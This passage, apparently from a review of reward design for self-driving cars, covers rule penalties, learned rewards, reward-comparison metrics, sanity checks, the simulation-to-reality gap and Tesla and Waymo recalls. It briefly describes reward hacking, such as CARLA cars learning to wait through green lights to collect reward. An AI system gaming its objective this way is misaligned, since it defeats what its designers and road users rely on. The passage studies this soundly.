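These violations greatly lowered the Transformer's driving score. On the routes of CARLA's first Leaderboard, it scored 29, compared with 93 for Gigaflow. It completed 84% of the distance and Gigaflow completed 97%, but infractions multiplied its score by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.95 for Gigaflow. The Transformer's rate of collisions with vehicles was lower than Gigaflow's on these routes and broadly similar across three CARLA benchmarks, although the scores alone might suggest that it was far more likely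 to hit another car. Much of the gap therefore comes from broken rules, and many of the red-light violations may only reflect the difference in definitions.

The random weights had the effect the team wanted. Drivers with a collision penalty in the lowest tenth of the range were involved in 49% of collisions during training, although if weights are independent, only about 19% of pairs of drivers include such a driver. The other driver's penalty made little difference, so a driver with a high collision penalty can still be hit by one with a low penalty. Changing the penalty for hitting the edge of the road mattered only when the penalty was very small. Increasing it above a quarter of its maximum made no visible difference. A small penalty for breaking a rule might therefore work as well as a large one, but a team has to measure this for each rule.

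### Training with and without rules

Talamini, Bartoli and colleagues (2020) tested the effect of rule terms more directly in *On the Impact of the Rules on Autonomous Drive Learning*. They used Flow, a much simpler traffic simulator than CARLA, to model a small network of straight one-way roads without traffic lights. Forty cars shared one policy. At each step, a hand-written reward gave each car its speed as a fraction of the maximum. One version also subtracted 1 point for each of three rules the car was breaking, while the other set these penalties to zero. The rules required cars to slow down near junctions, keep enough distance to stop behind the car ahead, and stay in the right-hand lane when it was free. The team repeated the experiment 20 times, far more than most studies of driving rewards.

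Drivers trained with the rules were slower and had fewer collisions. The team then varied the number of cars from 10 to 80. Collisions kept rising with traffic without the rules, but stayed much lower with them. Beyond a certain level of traffic, though, the cars trained with the rules got stuck in congestion, and adding more didn't increase the total distance driven.

The result is less general than it sounds, partly because neither reward penalized collisions. A crashed car stood still for a while and received no reward. In one version of the experiment it then rejoined the traffic, so it lost only roughly ten steps' worth of reward. Rule terms could improve safety a lot when the deterrent was this weak, but they might add much less to a reward that already penalizes collisions heavily.

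The rules also worked partly as a speed limit. When a driver saw no car ahead, the software recorded a gap of 50, the limit of its view. With the study's values for braking and car length, a driver can stop within that gap only at speeds up to about 13, so driving any faster breaks the distance rule even on an empty road, and the top speed was 50. A plain speed limit might have prevented many of the same collisions, but the experiment didn't test one.

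### Traffic that ignores the lights

In *GIN*, Yoo, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained a car to predict the movements of surrounding vehicles and avoid paths that would cross theirs. When testing it in CARLA, they had traffic ignore lights and signs "to create abnormal patterns". The hand-written reward concerned only how well the car followed its route, and a separate constraint limited the expected cost of collisions.

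| Method | Reached destination | Had a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning with no collision constraint | 48% | 44% |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision constraint | 54% | 35% |
| GIN | 76% | 19% |

Each figure is an average over five random seeds, with 100 episodes per seed. The differences are large compared with the spread between seeds, so they are good evidence that GIN avoids collisions better than the other two methods in this kind of traffic. The results don't show whether any of the cars would stop at a red light.

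The paper doesn't specify who ignored the lights. If only the surrounding cars did, the tested car faced unusually dangerous traffic and might have done better in ordinary conditions. If the tested car ignored them too, it may have learned to drive through junctions as if no one had right of way, and could do worse where other drivers rely on the lights. Even GIN had a collision in about one episode in five, so the result supports ranking the methods but doesn't show that any of them is safe.

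### Rules with an order of priority

Sometimes a car has to break one rule to keep a more important one, or to proceed at all. German law forbids crossing a solid line but makes an exception when an obstacle blocks the lane. In 2019 Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks* for such cases. A rulebook is a set of rules ordered by priority, in which two rules may rank equally.

Bogdoll, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Informed Reinforcement Learning for Situation-Aware Traffic Rule Exceptions*, turned the idea into a hand-written reward in CARLA. They used three rules, which were to avoid collisions, stay in lane and stay on the road. For each step, the rule part of the reward is

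r = −(c₁ × collision + ρ × c₂ × L × out of lane + ρ × L × off road)

"Collision", "out of lane" and "off road" are each 1 if the planned path breaks that rule and 0 if not. L is the distance travelled in the step, and c₁ and c₂ are scaling factors. On a clear road ρ is 1. When the car approaches an obstacle, ρ drops to 0.1, which reduces the penalty for leaving the lane to a tenth of its usual value but doesn't change the penalty for a collision.

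This would fix the delivery van problem, in which a penalty of 5 per second for driving in the opposite lane made the car wait forever. Cutting the penalty to 0.5 while the van is in the way makes passing worth 4 × (1 − 0.5) + 10 = 12 points, compared with 0 for waiting. On a clear road the penalty is still 5, so the car has no incentive to cross the line. Lowering the penalty to 0.5 everywhere would also get the car past the van, but it would weaken lane discipline on every other street.

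The team built 1,000 scenarios, each with an 80-metre path and an object blocking it. Among cars that planned a short path, those trained on the changing reward got further and finished more often than those trained with fixed penalties. The changing reward had no clear effect on cars that controlled speed and steering directly, which mostly failed under either reward. Most failures among the better cars happened because they returned to their lane too early.

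These tests don't fully show that the cars broke rules only when justified. The two main measures, distance and completion, don't count unnecessary violations. Oncoming traffic, the main reason not to cross a solid line, isn't part of the scenario definition. The reward also used information from the simulator about whether the lane was blocked. A real car would have to infer this from its sensors, and a false alarm would reduce the penalty for crossing the line when nothing was in the way. Qin (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Controlled Traffic Rule Exceptions*, the master's thesis behind the study, adds that the method may not work as well at higher speeds or with a longer list of rules.

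A weighted sum also doesn't guarantee the order of priority. If both scaling factors were 1 and L were in metres, driving ten metres out of lane would incur the same penalty as a collision, even with ρ at 0.1. Under a strict rulebook, a collision would always rank as worse than driving out of lane, whatever the distance.

### A stop sign at an empty junction

The main arguments for relaxing traffic rules in a test are that doing so isolates collision avoidance, that people bend rules, and that some situations require a car to break one. The main argument against it is that a rule can protect against hazards the simulator leaves out. A stop sign at a junction that looks empty is a good test of all four arguments.

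Leaving stop signs out of the objective is reasonable if the aim is to compare how well two methods avoid collisions. A penalty for running a stop sign would mix rule-following with collision avoidance in one score, because a car can run the sign at an empty junction, where there is nothing to hit. The comparison is sound if the sign is left out of both the reward and the score, and the conclusion covers only collision avoidance.

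The need for exceptions is a reason to write specific ones into the reward, as Bogdoll and colleagues did, but not to leave out stop signs altogether. A car in a blocked lane, for example, has to cross the line or wait indefinitely. Leaving out the stop-sign term makes stopping optional at every sign, even though a car can always stop at an empty junction and doing so takes three seconds.

People do bend this rule, and many drivers slow down at an empty junction without quite stopping. A reward learned from their driving doesn't necessarily produce the same mixture, however. Suppose that maximum-entropy IRL fits a cost d for the delay of stopping and a cost w for running the sign. Then

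P(stop) = 1 / (1 + exp(d − w))

If 80% of the recorded drivers stop, w comes out 1.4 higher than d. If 40% stop, it comes out 0.4 lower. A policy trained to maximise this reward always picks the option with the smaller penalty, so at an empty junction it obeys every stop sign in the first case and runs every one in the second, even though the difference between the two groups of drivers is modest.

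The argument about missing hazards matters most for a safety claim. If a collision loses 1,000 points and stopping loses 3, rolling through scores better on average whenever the chance of a collision is below 0.3%. When the policy has full privileged state, a junction that looks empty is empty, so rolling through is the right choice.

On a real street, a hedge might hide an approaching car at one crossing in a hundred, and rolling through might end in a collision half of those times. The chance of a collision is then 0.5%, and rolling through loses 5 points on average. If stopping removes that risk, it is the better choice under the same reward. The policy learned to roll because the simulator had no hedges. A stop-sign penalty above 3 would have taught it to stop even without simulated hedges.

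Simulating the hedge is an alternative, and in some ways a better one, because the car could learn to stop where its view is poor and save three seconds where the view is clear. The Tartu team assumed perfect observation and says that its policies must train with hidden objects and sensor errors before they can work in practice. But such training covers only the hazards that a team thinks of and models well. A required stop also protects against dangers that nobody put into the simulator, such as cyclists without lights or cars that the sensors miss.

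Other drivers also rely on the stop sign, because they decide when to go partly by assuming that a car facing one will stop. Improving the car's own vision cannot replace this function. In the Tartu scenarios, the two cars could work out the order between themselves, but a person on the main road has no way to know that the approaching car ignores the sign.

A study can therefore leave out the stop-sign rule when comparing methods of avoiding collisions. A study that makes claims about safety on real roads should keep the rule in both the reward and the score, unless the simulator includes the hazards the rule guards against and drivers who rely on it. Researchers should also separate harmless violations from dangerous ones, as the Tartu team did by watching recordings, because neither a count of 117 violations nor a score that omits them shows how dangerous the driving was.

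### Rule-breaking on public roads

In early 2022 Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars in the United States over a feature that let them roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) if they detected no other road users nearby. The feature was part of the test version of Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that a human must supervise. The recall treated the feature as a safety defect, although Tesla said it knew of no crashes or injuries connected with it. Tesla issued a software update to disable it.

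The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has since examined a wider range of violations. Its *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation covering an estimated 2.9 million Teslas. At that point NHTSA had 58 reports of violations, involving 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to the insurance publication Carrier Management (2025). In six of the reports, a car using FSD ran a red light at a junction and crashed into other vehicles.

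These reports don't show that anyone left red lights out of an objective. A car may run a light because it misread it or because it read it correctly and went anyway, and only the second would point to the reward. NHTSA's letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), covers both possibilities, since the agency planned to assess how well FSD detects signals, signs and lane markings and how it responds to them. The same uncertainty applies to a fatal crash in New Jersey, where a Model 3 ran a stop sign. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, reports that Tesla's own data confirm that its driver assistance was on at the time.

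In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition about Tesla's robotaxis. According to the agency's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), the petitioner alleged that the cars speed in school zones and supplied links to three videos. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition, and its file lists no crashes. In a simulated town without children, little besides a penalty for exceeding the limit would make a car slow down in a school zone.

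The rule on school buses is an even clearer case of one that protects people a driver may not see. Traffic has to stop for a bus with flashing red lights because a child may step out from behind it. Waymo recalled its driverless cars in December 2025 over a defect that could make them pass such buses after slowing or stopping. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is now reviewing whether the software update fixed the problem. Most of the incidents happened after November 2025, when Waymo said it had updated every affected car. The cause is still under investigation, but one would expect a car that treats the bus as an ordinary obstacle and sees nobody in the road to stop and then drive on.

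Later in November 2026, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over two more problems. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. CARLA's driving score penalizes failing to yield to an emergency vehicle, but it has no penalty for passing a stopped school bus or disobeying a police officer, so a policy could do either and still get a perfect score.

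## Whether a good drive shows a good reward

A driving score measures how well a policy drives, which depends on the reward but also on the training algorithm, the data the policy started from, any safety filter and the controller that turns its plans into steering. A good score alone therefore can't justify Premise 3's claim that the learned reward is responsible for good driving.

Several of the learned rewards discussed so far raise this problem. The policy Chen and colleagues trained with DriveReward had already learned to drive by imitation, so the reward accounts for at most the rise from 40.2 to 51.4 on Bench2Drive. DriveMind's cars barely moved without the hand-written part of their reward. In TreeIRL, the search that proposes the paths deserves part of the credit.

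Bad driving is just as hard to attribute to the reward. *DriveVLM-RL* compared many reward methods in CARLA's Town 2, including three from robotics that use vision-language models. Cars trained with those three hardly moved throughout training, so they had few collisions. The rewards may give a parked car the highest total, or training may have failed to find behaviour that scores higher. Using each reward to score a parked car and a competent drive by another system would show which.

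### One reward, four different scores

Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025), in *CaRL*, show how much a result can depend on training settings. They compared two hand-written rewards in CARLA, using policies with privileged state. Their own reward for each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route that the car completes in that step. Each p is a penalty factor between 0 and 1, which equals 1 unless the car breaks a soft constraint such as the speed limit. T is 1 if the car collides or runs a red light, and 0 otherwise. Either event also ends the episode, so the car gets no reward for the rest of the route. A perfect drive earns a total reward of 100.

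The other reward comes from Roach, an earlier CARLA planner. It adds up separate terms for speed, position and heading, each measured against what a set of hand-written driving rules would do. This gives the policy more guidance at every step, but it also rewards the policy for copying the rules' mistakes.

The team trained policies on both rewards with PPO, which computes each update from a batch of simulated steps. The table shows driving scores on longest6 v2, a set of 36 routes, each 1 to 2 kilometres long, in Towns 1 to 6. It gives the average score over five training runs and the spread between runs.

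| Reward | Batch of 256 steps | Batch of 1,024 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Roach (many terms) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| CaRL (route completion) | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

A team that tested only the smaller batch would conclude that Roach's reward is better by 13 points. With the larger batch and the same two rewards, CaRL's is better by 36. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that large batches smooth out random variation in the updates, which makes training more likely to get stuck. With Roach's reward, the car got stuck standing still on many routes, earning high rewards for position and heading but low ones for speed.

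Other settings matter as much. Agents trained with Roach's reward scored 22 under Roach's original training settings, but 2 when the team raised only the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. They scored 33 when the team replaced the whole group of settings with one developed for Atari games.

The final CaRL policy scored 64, which is 42 points more than Roach with its original settings. Most of that gap came from changes other than the reward itself. Better settings raised the score with Roach's reward from 22 to 34, including one point from a change in how the policy picks its actions in the test. Switching to the new, simple reward and a larger batch raised the score to 38. Further changes to the setup lowered it to 31, and thirty times as much training data, with still larger batches, raised it to 64. The new reward deserves some credit for that last gain, because large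 batches make it practical to train on so much data, and training on Roach's reward broke down with large batches.

Sometimes a fault in a drive can be traced directly to the reward. Some of the cars trained on Roach's reward learned to wait at green lights. A car gets reward for having the right speed, which is zero at a red light. CARLA's lights stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so a car that waits through the green soon gets reward again for standing still. This is reward hacking, like the detour around the stop line in the Tartu experiments.

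A car can also drive well when its reward doesn't favour driving. Jaeger and colleagues describe an earlier study whose reward penalised only collisions and leaving the road. A parked car would get the best possible total if other traffic reacted to it. The study's car drove anyway, because its training also included behaviour cloning and because the study used replayed traffic, which doesn't react and so runs into a car that stands still.

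### Rewards that agree until something changes

Even if a team has ruled out every explanation for the good driving except the learned reward, many other rewards would have produced the same driving. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020) give a simple example with three outcomes in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. The user likes A best, then B, then C, but the learned reward ranks A first, then C, then B. The trained agent chooses A whenever it is available, so it looks perfect, but without A it chooses C, the outcome the user likes least.

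A car can pass a cyclist safely even if its learned reward is wrong. Most people would rank a wide pass first, staying behind the cyclist second and squeezing past last. A reward that swaps the last two still produces a wide pass whenever the opposite lane is free. When oncoming traffic fills that lane, a car with this reward squeezes past instead of waiting.

Changing the dynamics can also reveal a difference between two rewards. Gleave and colleagues built two rewards for a nine-square grid. Both lead to the same best route if every move goes as intended, but the best routes differ if the agent sometimes slips sideways. Under one reward, it then becomes worth taking a penalty of 1 to stay away from a square with a penalty of 4. Two driving rewards could likewise lead to the same driving on dry roads but different driving on ice.

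### Training a new policy on the old reward

Many methods learn a reward and a policy together. The reward then needs to be accurate only in the situations that policy encounters. A new policy starts out behaving more or less at random, so it encounters quite different situations.

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, learned rewards from comparisons, froze them, and used them to train new policies from scratch. One experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and another used a small grid with two rooms. The experiments didn't involve driving. The team generated the comparisons from a known true reward, so they could measure how well each policy performed under it.

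In HalfCheetah, the team varied how much practice the original policy got while the reward was still being learned. More practice made the original policy better but the new policies worse. With 8 million steps of practice, nearly all the clips in the comparisons showed good running, while with 1 million they showed a wider range of performance. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward learned from the better clips had too little information about bad and middling behaviour to guide an untrained policy. The same pattern could arise in driving if all the clips show competent driving.

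In the two-room grid, the agent was supposed to stay in the inner room, and the original policies rarely left it. The learned reward was therefore trained on little data from the outer room and sometimes gave high values there by accident. Some of the new policies were drawn to those values and earned almost nothing under the true reward. Averaging five separately trained reward networks solved the problem in this grid, because the networks seldom gave accidental high values in the same places. McKinney and colleagues don't know whether averaging would work at a larger scale. Longer practice had no clear effect in the grid.

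Gleave and colleagues found an even sharper contrast with adversarial IRL. In a simple maze, a policy trained on the true reward had a return of −5.2. The policies learned alongside two adversarial IRL rewards did about as well, at −5.4 and −5.1, but new policies trained on those same rewards got −27.3 and −30.7. The original policies' returns were therefore a poor guide to the quality of the rewards.

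Learned rewards can pass this test. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* used 1,429 comparisons of laps by 19 cars in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 to learn how heavily to reward progress along the track. New agents trained on the resulting reward drove all 552 cars in the game and averaged 270.7 seconds a lap, compared with 276.0 with the game's default reward. This was an easy version of the test, though, because the track stayed the same and the researchers learned only one of the reward's weights.

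In a city-driving study, retraining requires another full round of training, which may be why few teams do it. It is still the most direct test of whether a team has learned a reward or just a policy. Using a different training algorithm the second time would make the test stricter.

### Low error and high regret

An easier and more common check is to measure the reward's error on data held back from its training. In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) worked out mathematically what a low error guarantees. Their results apply to learned rewards in general, not to any one simulator. They concern regret, the true value lost by following the trained policy instead of the best one, on a scale from 0 for the best possible policy to 1 for the worst.

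The first result is reassuring. If the data give every combination of state and action at least some probability, then a low enough error keeps regret below any limit one cares to set. The trouble is how low. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri gives this condition for keeping regret below L:

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × min D × L

Here ε is the learned reward's average error, as a share of the true reward's range. R is the true reward, J is the expected return of a policy, and min D is the probability of the rarest combination of state and action in the data.

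Returns can't differ by more than the range of R divided by 1 − γ, so everything before min D comes to at most 0.71. In a tiny world with a million combinations, all equally common in the data, and a regret limit of 0.1, the average error has to be below 0.00000007. Real driving has far more combinations, and the dangerous ones are much rarer than average. A better proof could loosen the condition by at most a factor of √2.

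The second result is that for any fixed error, there are realistic datasets on which a learned reward can stay within that error and still favor a terrible policy. For example, if 0.1% of the data shows a car immediately swinging into the oncoming lane and staying there, a learned reward could give that driving the highest score and still have an average error of no more than 0.1%.

Ordinary testing would probably miss such a fault, because the test clips come from the same source as the training clips and rarely show this behaviour. Reinforcement learning is much more likely to expose it, because it moves the policy towards behaviour that the reward function scores too highly, which the data often barely cover.

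Many teams try to prevent this by keeping the new policy close to a reference policy, as IRL-VLA does with its imitation term. Fluri and colleagues show that the new policy is sure to beat the reference if the error is low enough, but that for any fixed error and any fixed strength of the restraint, some data still allow high regret. In some settings, no data would be safe. For example, if 100 bad policies have no situations in common, at least one must account for 1% of the data or less, so a learned reward could overrate that policy and stay within an allowed error of 1%.

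These worst-case results prove that a bad reward with a low error exists, but not that a learning algorithm is likely to produce it. Lukas Fluri points out that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures the theory explains. A low test error is therefore some evidence in a reward's favour, but a safety claim requires ruling out the bad case. DriveReward was wrong about collisions for roughly one path in five, which is far too high an error to do that.

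### Measuring the distance between two rewards

Gleave and colleagues also proposed a way to compare two rewards without training any policy. They call it the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison, or EPIC distance. The difficulty is that two rewards can look different and still always lead to the same best behaviour. Doubling every reward changes nothing, for instance. Neither does adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step, where Φ is any fixed score for states, s is the state before the step and s′ the state after it. Over a long drive, these additions cancel out except for an amount that depends on the starting point. EPIC strips out both kinds of difference in four steps:

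1. Choose the transitions on which to compare the rewards. Each consists of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Convert each reward to a standard form, C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]. E is an average over randomly drawn actions A and states S and S′. Any Φ cancels here.
3. Compute the correlation ρ between the two standard forms across the chosen transitions.
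4. Take √((1 − ρ)/2) as the distance.

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. A small distance puts an upper bound on regret even if the dynamics change, a guarantee that test drives can't provide. A large distance doesn't prove that anything will go wrong.

The ceiling is only useful if the chosen transitions include what the trained policies will do. To show this, Gleave and colleagues designed a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward everywhere except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. When they chose transitions from random movement, Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017, smaller than that of a learned reward that trained good policies. With transitions from an expert, it was almost zero. Yet policies trained on Mirage did terribly. The fault showed up when they mixed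 random and expert movement, which gave a distance of 0.397. For driving, the comparison should therefore include clumsy and reckless driving along with good driving.

EPIC also needs a second reward to compare with, and nobody has the true reward for city driving. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned rewards with one another and trusting the larger groups that agree. Agreement is weak evidence if all the rewards were learned from the same recordings, because they would share the same gaps. EPIC is more convincing when researchers write down a reward, generate artificial demonstrations from it, and measure how close the learning method gets to the original. This tests the method but gives little evidence about the particular reward it later learns from people.

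### Comparing rankings with people's

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC) needs no true reward, only a person who can rank some drives. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, define it from pairs of drives. If P is the number of pairs that the person and the reward put in the same order, and Q the number they put in opposite orders, then without ties

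TAC = (P − Q) / (P + Q)

The result is 1 for full agreement and −1 for a complete reversal. The full formula adds a correction for ties.

In the example driving task, a hand-written reward gives 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A fourth option succeeds 90% of the time and crashes 10% of the time, so its average reward is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4. The reward ranks this gamble above staying parked, but most people would rank it below. The two rankings agree on the other five pairs, which gives a TAC of (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67.

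Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for a small grid game. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% of the time when they also saw the TAC.

TAC weights every pair of drives equally, which is a serious weakness for safety. Suppose a person ranks 100 drives and puts the only crash last. A reward that puts the crash first but orders the other 99 drives the same way gets 99 of the 4,950 pairs wrong. Its TAC is still 0.96, even though training a policy on it would encourage crashing.

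In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) chose TAC over training policies partly because it considers all the drives, not only the top-ranked ones. That suits judging how well a reward matches someone's views overall, but reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward the top of the ranking, so mistakes there do the most damage. They also took their test drives from policies trained on the true reward, and these drives are unlikely to include the behavior that a policy trained on a faulty reward would discover.

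Their results are still informative about driving rewards. Language models worked from written descriptions to recover two known rewards for a group of automated cars on a highway. The cars were simulated in Flow, the traffic simulator that Talamini and colleagues also used. For the reward that only favoured a high average speed, the TAC was between 0.94 and 1.00. For the reward that balanced speed against safe distances, no method working from a description scored above 0.27, so these methods did not capture the trade-off between speed and safety well.

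### Eight sanity checks

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) offer eight checks for reward functions, most of which take a calculator and some thought. A reward that fails any of the first four has a problem, and failing any of the other four is a warning. Knox and colleagues designed the checks for hand-written rewards but suggest that the checks could partly evaluate learned ones too. How well that works depends on the check.

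| Check | Sign of trouble | Usable on a learned reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | It pays for a way of driving instead of a result | Only if people can read its terms |
| Preference order | It ranks two drives the opposite way from nearly everyone | Yes |
| Risk tolerance | It accepts more risk of a crash than people would | Yes, given an acceptable crash rate |
| Loopholes | A trained car's bad habit earns more than the same drive without it | Yes, after training a policy |
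| Missing attributes | It ignores a result that people care about | Yes, by scoring altered drives |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same result | Only if people can read its terms |
| Trial and error | The team adjusted it until the cars drove well | Yes, if the team kept records |
| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out the reward, discount factor, step length or end of an episode | Yes |

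Knox and colleagues applied the checks to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, which used several simulators, including CARLA. At least 13 of the reward functions favoured a particular way of driving. For example, one penalised lane changes, which would discourage a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably.

Nine of the ten papers examined closely gave enough detail to calculate totals for whole drives. The rewards in seven of those nine gave a higher total to a car that crashes halfway to its destination than to one that never leaves its parking space. All eight teams that explained how they designed their reward used trial and error. Trial and error can fit a reward to one algorithm and one test, and CaRL's results show how badly such a reward may perform when a setting changes.

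The risk-tolerance check asks how likely a crash can be before the reward favours staying parked. If p is the chance of finishing safely, the balance point is where

total for parking = p × total for finishing + (1 − p) × total for crashing

Suppose a reward function assigns −10 to a crash, 0 to staying parked and +10 to a finished trip. If p is the chance of finishing, driving and staying parked have the same expected reward when 10p − 10(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 0.5. Setting off therefore scores higher whenever the chance of a crash is below 50%. Knox and colleagues convert this threshold into distance by assuming that crashes happen halfway through a trip. For 10-kilometre trips, a car that crashes every 15 kilometres would score as well as a parked one. Raising the threshold to at least 100,000 kilometres per crash would require a crash reward of about −100,000.

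Even the strictest of the nine rewards would rate a car as acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as the team's rough estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17.

A reward that fails these checks can still train a car to drive fairly carefully. With the values above, cutting the chance of a crash from 40% to 1% raises the average total from 2 to 9.8, so driving well still earns much more. Under CaRL's reward, a crash halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49 and staying parked earns 0, so the reward fails the preference check, yet CaRL had the fewest collisions of the learned planners in its team's comparison on CARLA. CARLA's driving score has the same flaw. This flaw matters when no safe drive is available, for instance in thick fog, or when a little more risk brings some other benefit, such as saving three seconds by running a red light.

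A practical reason for mild penalties is that a car crashes constantly when it starts learning, and a huge penalty may teach it never to move. Jaeger and colleagues keep T small for this reason. Knox and colleagues propose starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves, so that the finished car has trained on the reward its designers intend.

### Checking a reward learned from people

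The preference and risk checks suit learned rewards particularly well because they work even on a neural network that nobody can interpret, and they need only three drives: one where the car stays parked, one where it finishes the route and one where it crashes halfway. They also test a known weakness of rewards learned from comparisons, which give little information about how much a crash matters. Many learned rewards add or subtract something at every step, so the parked drive has to last a full episode.

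TAC also works if the rankings weren't used to fit the reward, since a reward will tend to agree with the rankings it was fitted to. Researchers should report crashes and near misses separately so that hundreds of ordinary pairs don't obscure them.

A team can look for missing attributes by changing one thing in a drive and scoring it again. In CARLA, a team can easily replay a drive through a junction with the light changed from green to red and everything else the same. If the total reward doesn't drop, the reward function doesn't penalize running the red light in that situation, even if the trained car drove lawfully.

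## How simulated streets differ from real ones

Replaying a drive with the light changed to red shows how a reward function scores driving at a simulated junction. Premise 4 is the further claim that the trained car will drive on the road as it does in the simulator. A reward function can pass every check and still train a car that runs wide on a real bend, because the simulated tyres gripped better than real ones.

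### Defining the reality gap

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) uses "reality gap" for any difference between a simulation and the real world, such as in a camera image, another driver's reaction or a braking distance. It distinguishes this gap from related ideas such as *fidelity*, which is how accurately a model reproduces particular properties of the real thing. One simulator can have high fidelity for braking and low fidelity for lidar. *Realism* is a looser word for resemblance. A simulator can render a street that looks like a photograph and still get braking distances wrong.

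*Domain shift* is a difference between two sets of data, usually the data a system was trained on and the data it receives in use. It can also occur without a simulator, as when a policy trained on recordings from one city drives in another. Randomness between simulator runs makes the gap between simulated and real streets harder to measure, but even a perfectly repeatable simulator can repeat the same errors in every run.

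A difference between simulated and real streets affects a test result only if it changes the car's driving enough to turn a pass into a failure or a failure into a pass. Better-looking images may leave the driving unchanged, while a small delay can cause a collision if the car was already braking late.

### Six components of a test

The same study divides a driving test into six components. The table gives a hypothetical example of each, using a car that was trained on a reward fitted to human drivers and is approaching a cyclist to pass. The examples assume that traffic drives on the right.

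| Component | What could happen on the road | Does a privileged-state test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario (road and weather) | The cyclist swerves around a pothole that the simulated road didn't have | Only as simulated |
| Actors (other road users) | An oncoming driver speeds up, and the car runs out of room to pass | Only as simulated |
| Perception | The camera loses the cyclist against a dark hedge, and the car drives on as if the lane were empty | No |
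| Localisation (the car's estimate of its own position) | The car is 40 cm further right than it estimates, and passes 40 cm closer | No |
| Actuation (steering, brakes and vehicle dynamics) | The car responds slowly to the steering and returns to its lane late | Only as simulated |
| Computing platform | A braking command arrives 0.2 seconds late, and at 50 km/h the car covers 2.8 metres in that time | Usually not |

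A test with privileged state leaves out perception and localisation, and usually the computing platform too, since a simulator can pause until the policy has finished calculating. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, still permits idealised perception in its virtual tests, but it also requires physical tests to verify the simulation.

Training on a reward can make a car more sensitive to these differences. Suppose reward A trains a car to stop 1 metre before the line at a red light, and reward B trains one to stop 4 metres before it. In the simulator, A scores slightly higher because its car keeps moving for longer. On real cars with an extra delay of 0.2 seconds, both travel 2.8 metres further if neither policy corrects for it. Car B still stops 1.2 metres before the line, but car A stops 1.8 metres past it. So even the ranking of two rewards can reverse on the road.

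### False confidence and false alarms

If the simulator is easier to drive in than the road, a car can pass a simulated test and fail the real one. This is *false confidence*. A *false alarm* is a failure that happens only in the simulator.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors using a small-scale car on indoor tracks a few metres across. They built a matching simulation and tested two driving systems, neither of which used a learned reward. One steered directly from camera images and had learned by imitating real laps. The other located obstacles with lidar and used a conventional planner to steer around them.

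The team also ran two kinds of mixed test. In one, the real car moved around the real room but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, it received real sensor data with virtual objects added. Both systems completed every run on an easy course in every kind of test. The table shows how many runs on the other courses ended in a collision or outside the lane.

| System and course | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual objects added | Real car, real surroundings |
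|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera, difficult course | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Lidar, difficult course | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Lidar, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | – | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Lidar, difficult course, exact obstacle positions | 0 of 8 | – | – | 0 of 8 |

The camera system's simulated failures on the difficult course were false alarms, probably because it had been trained only on real images and the rendered ones were unfamiliar. For a policy trained on CARLA's images, real streets would be the unfamiliar ones. In the unfamiliar room, simulation made the camera system look more reliable than it was, apparently because it didn't reproduce the background changes that disrupted the system.

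The lidar system's results matter most for tests with privileged state. It failed half of its real runs on the difficult course and none of its simulated ones. The numbers are small, but a system that truly failed half the time would have only a 1 in 256 chance of completing eight runs in a row. When the team gave the planner exact obstacle positions, it completed every run, simulated and real. Simulation and reality then agreed completely, but neither set of runs contained the fault that had made the real car fail.

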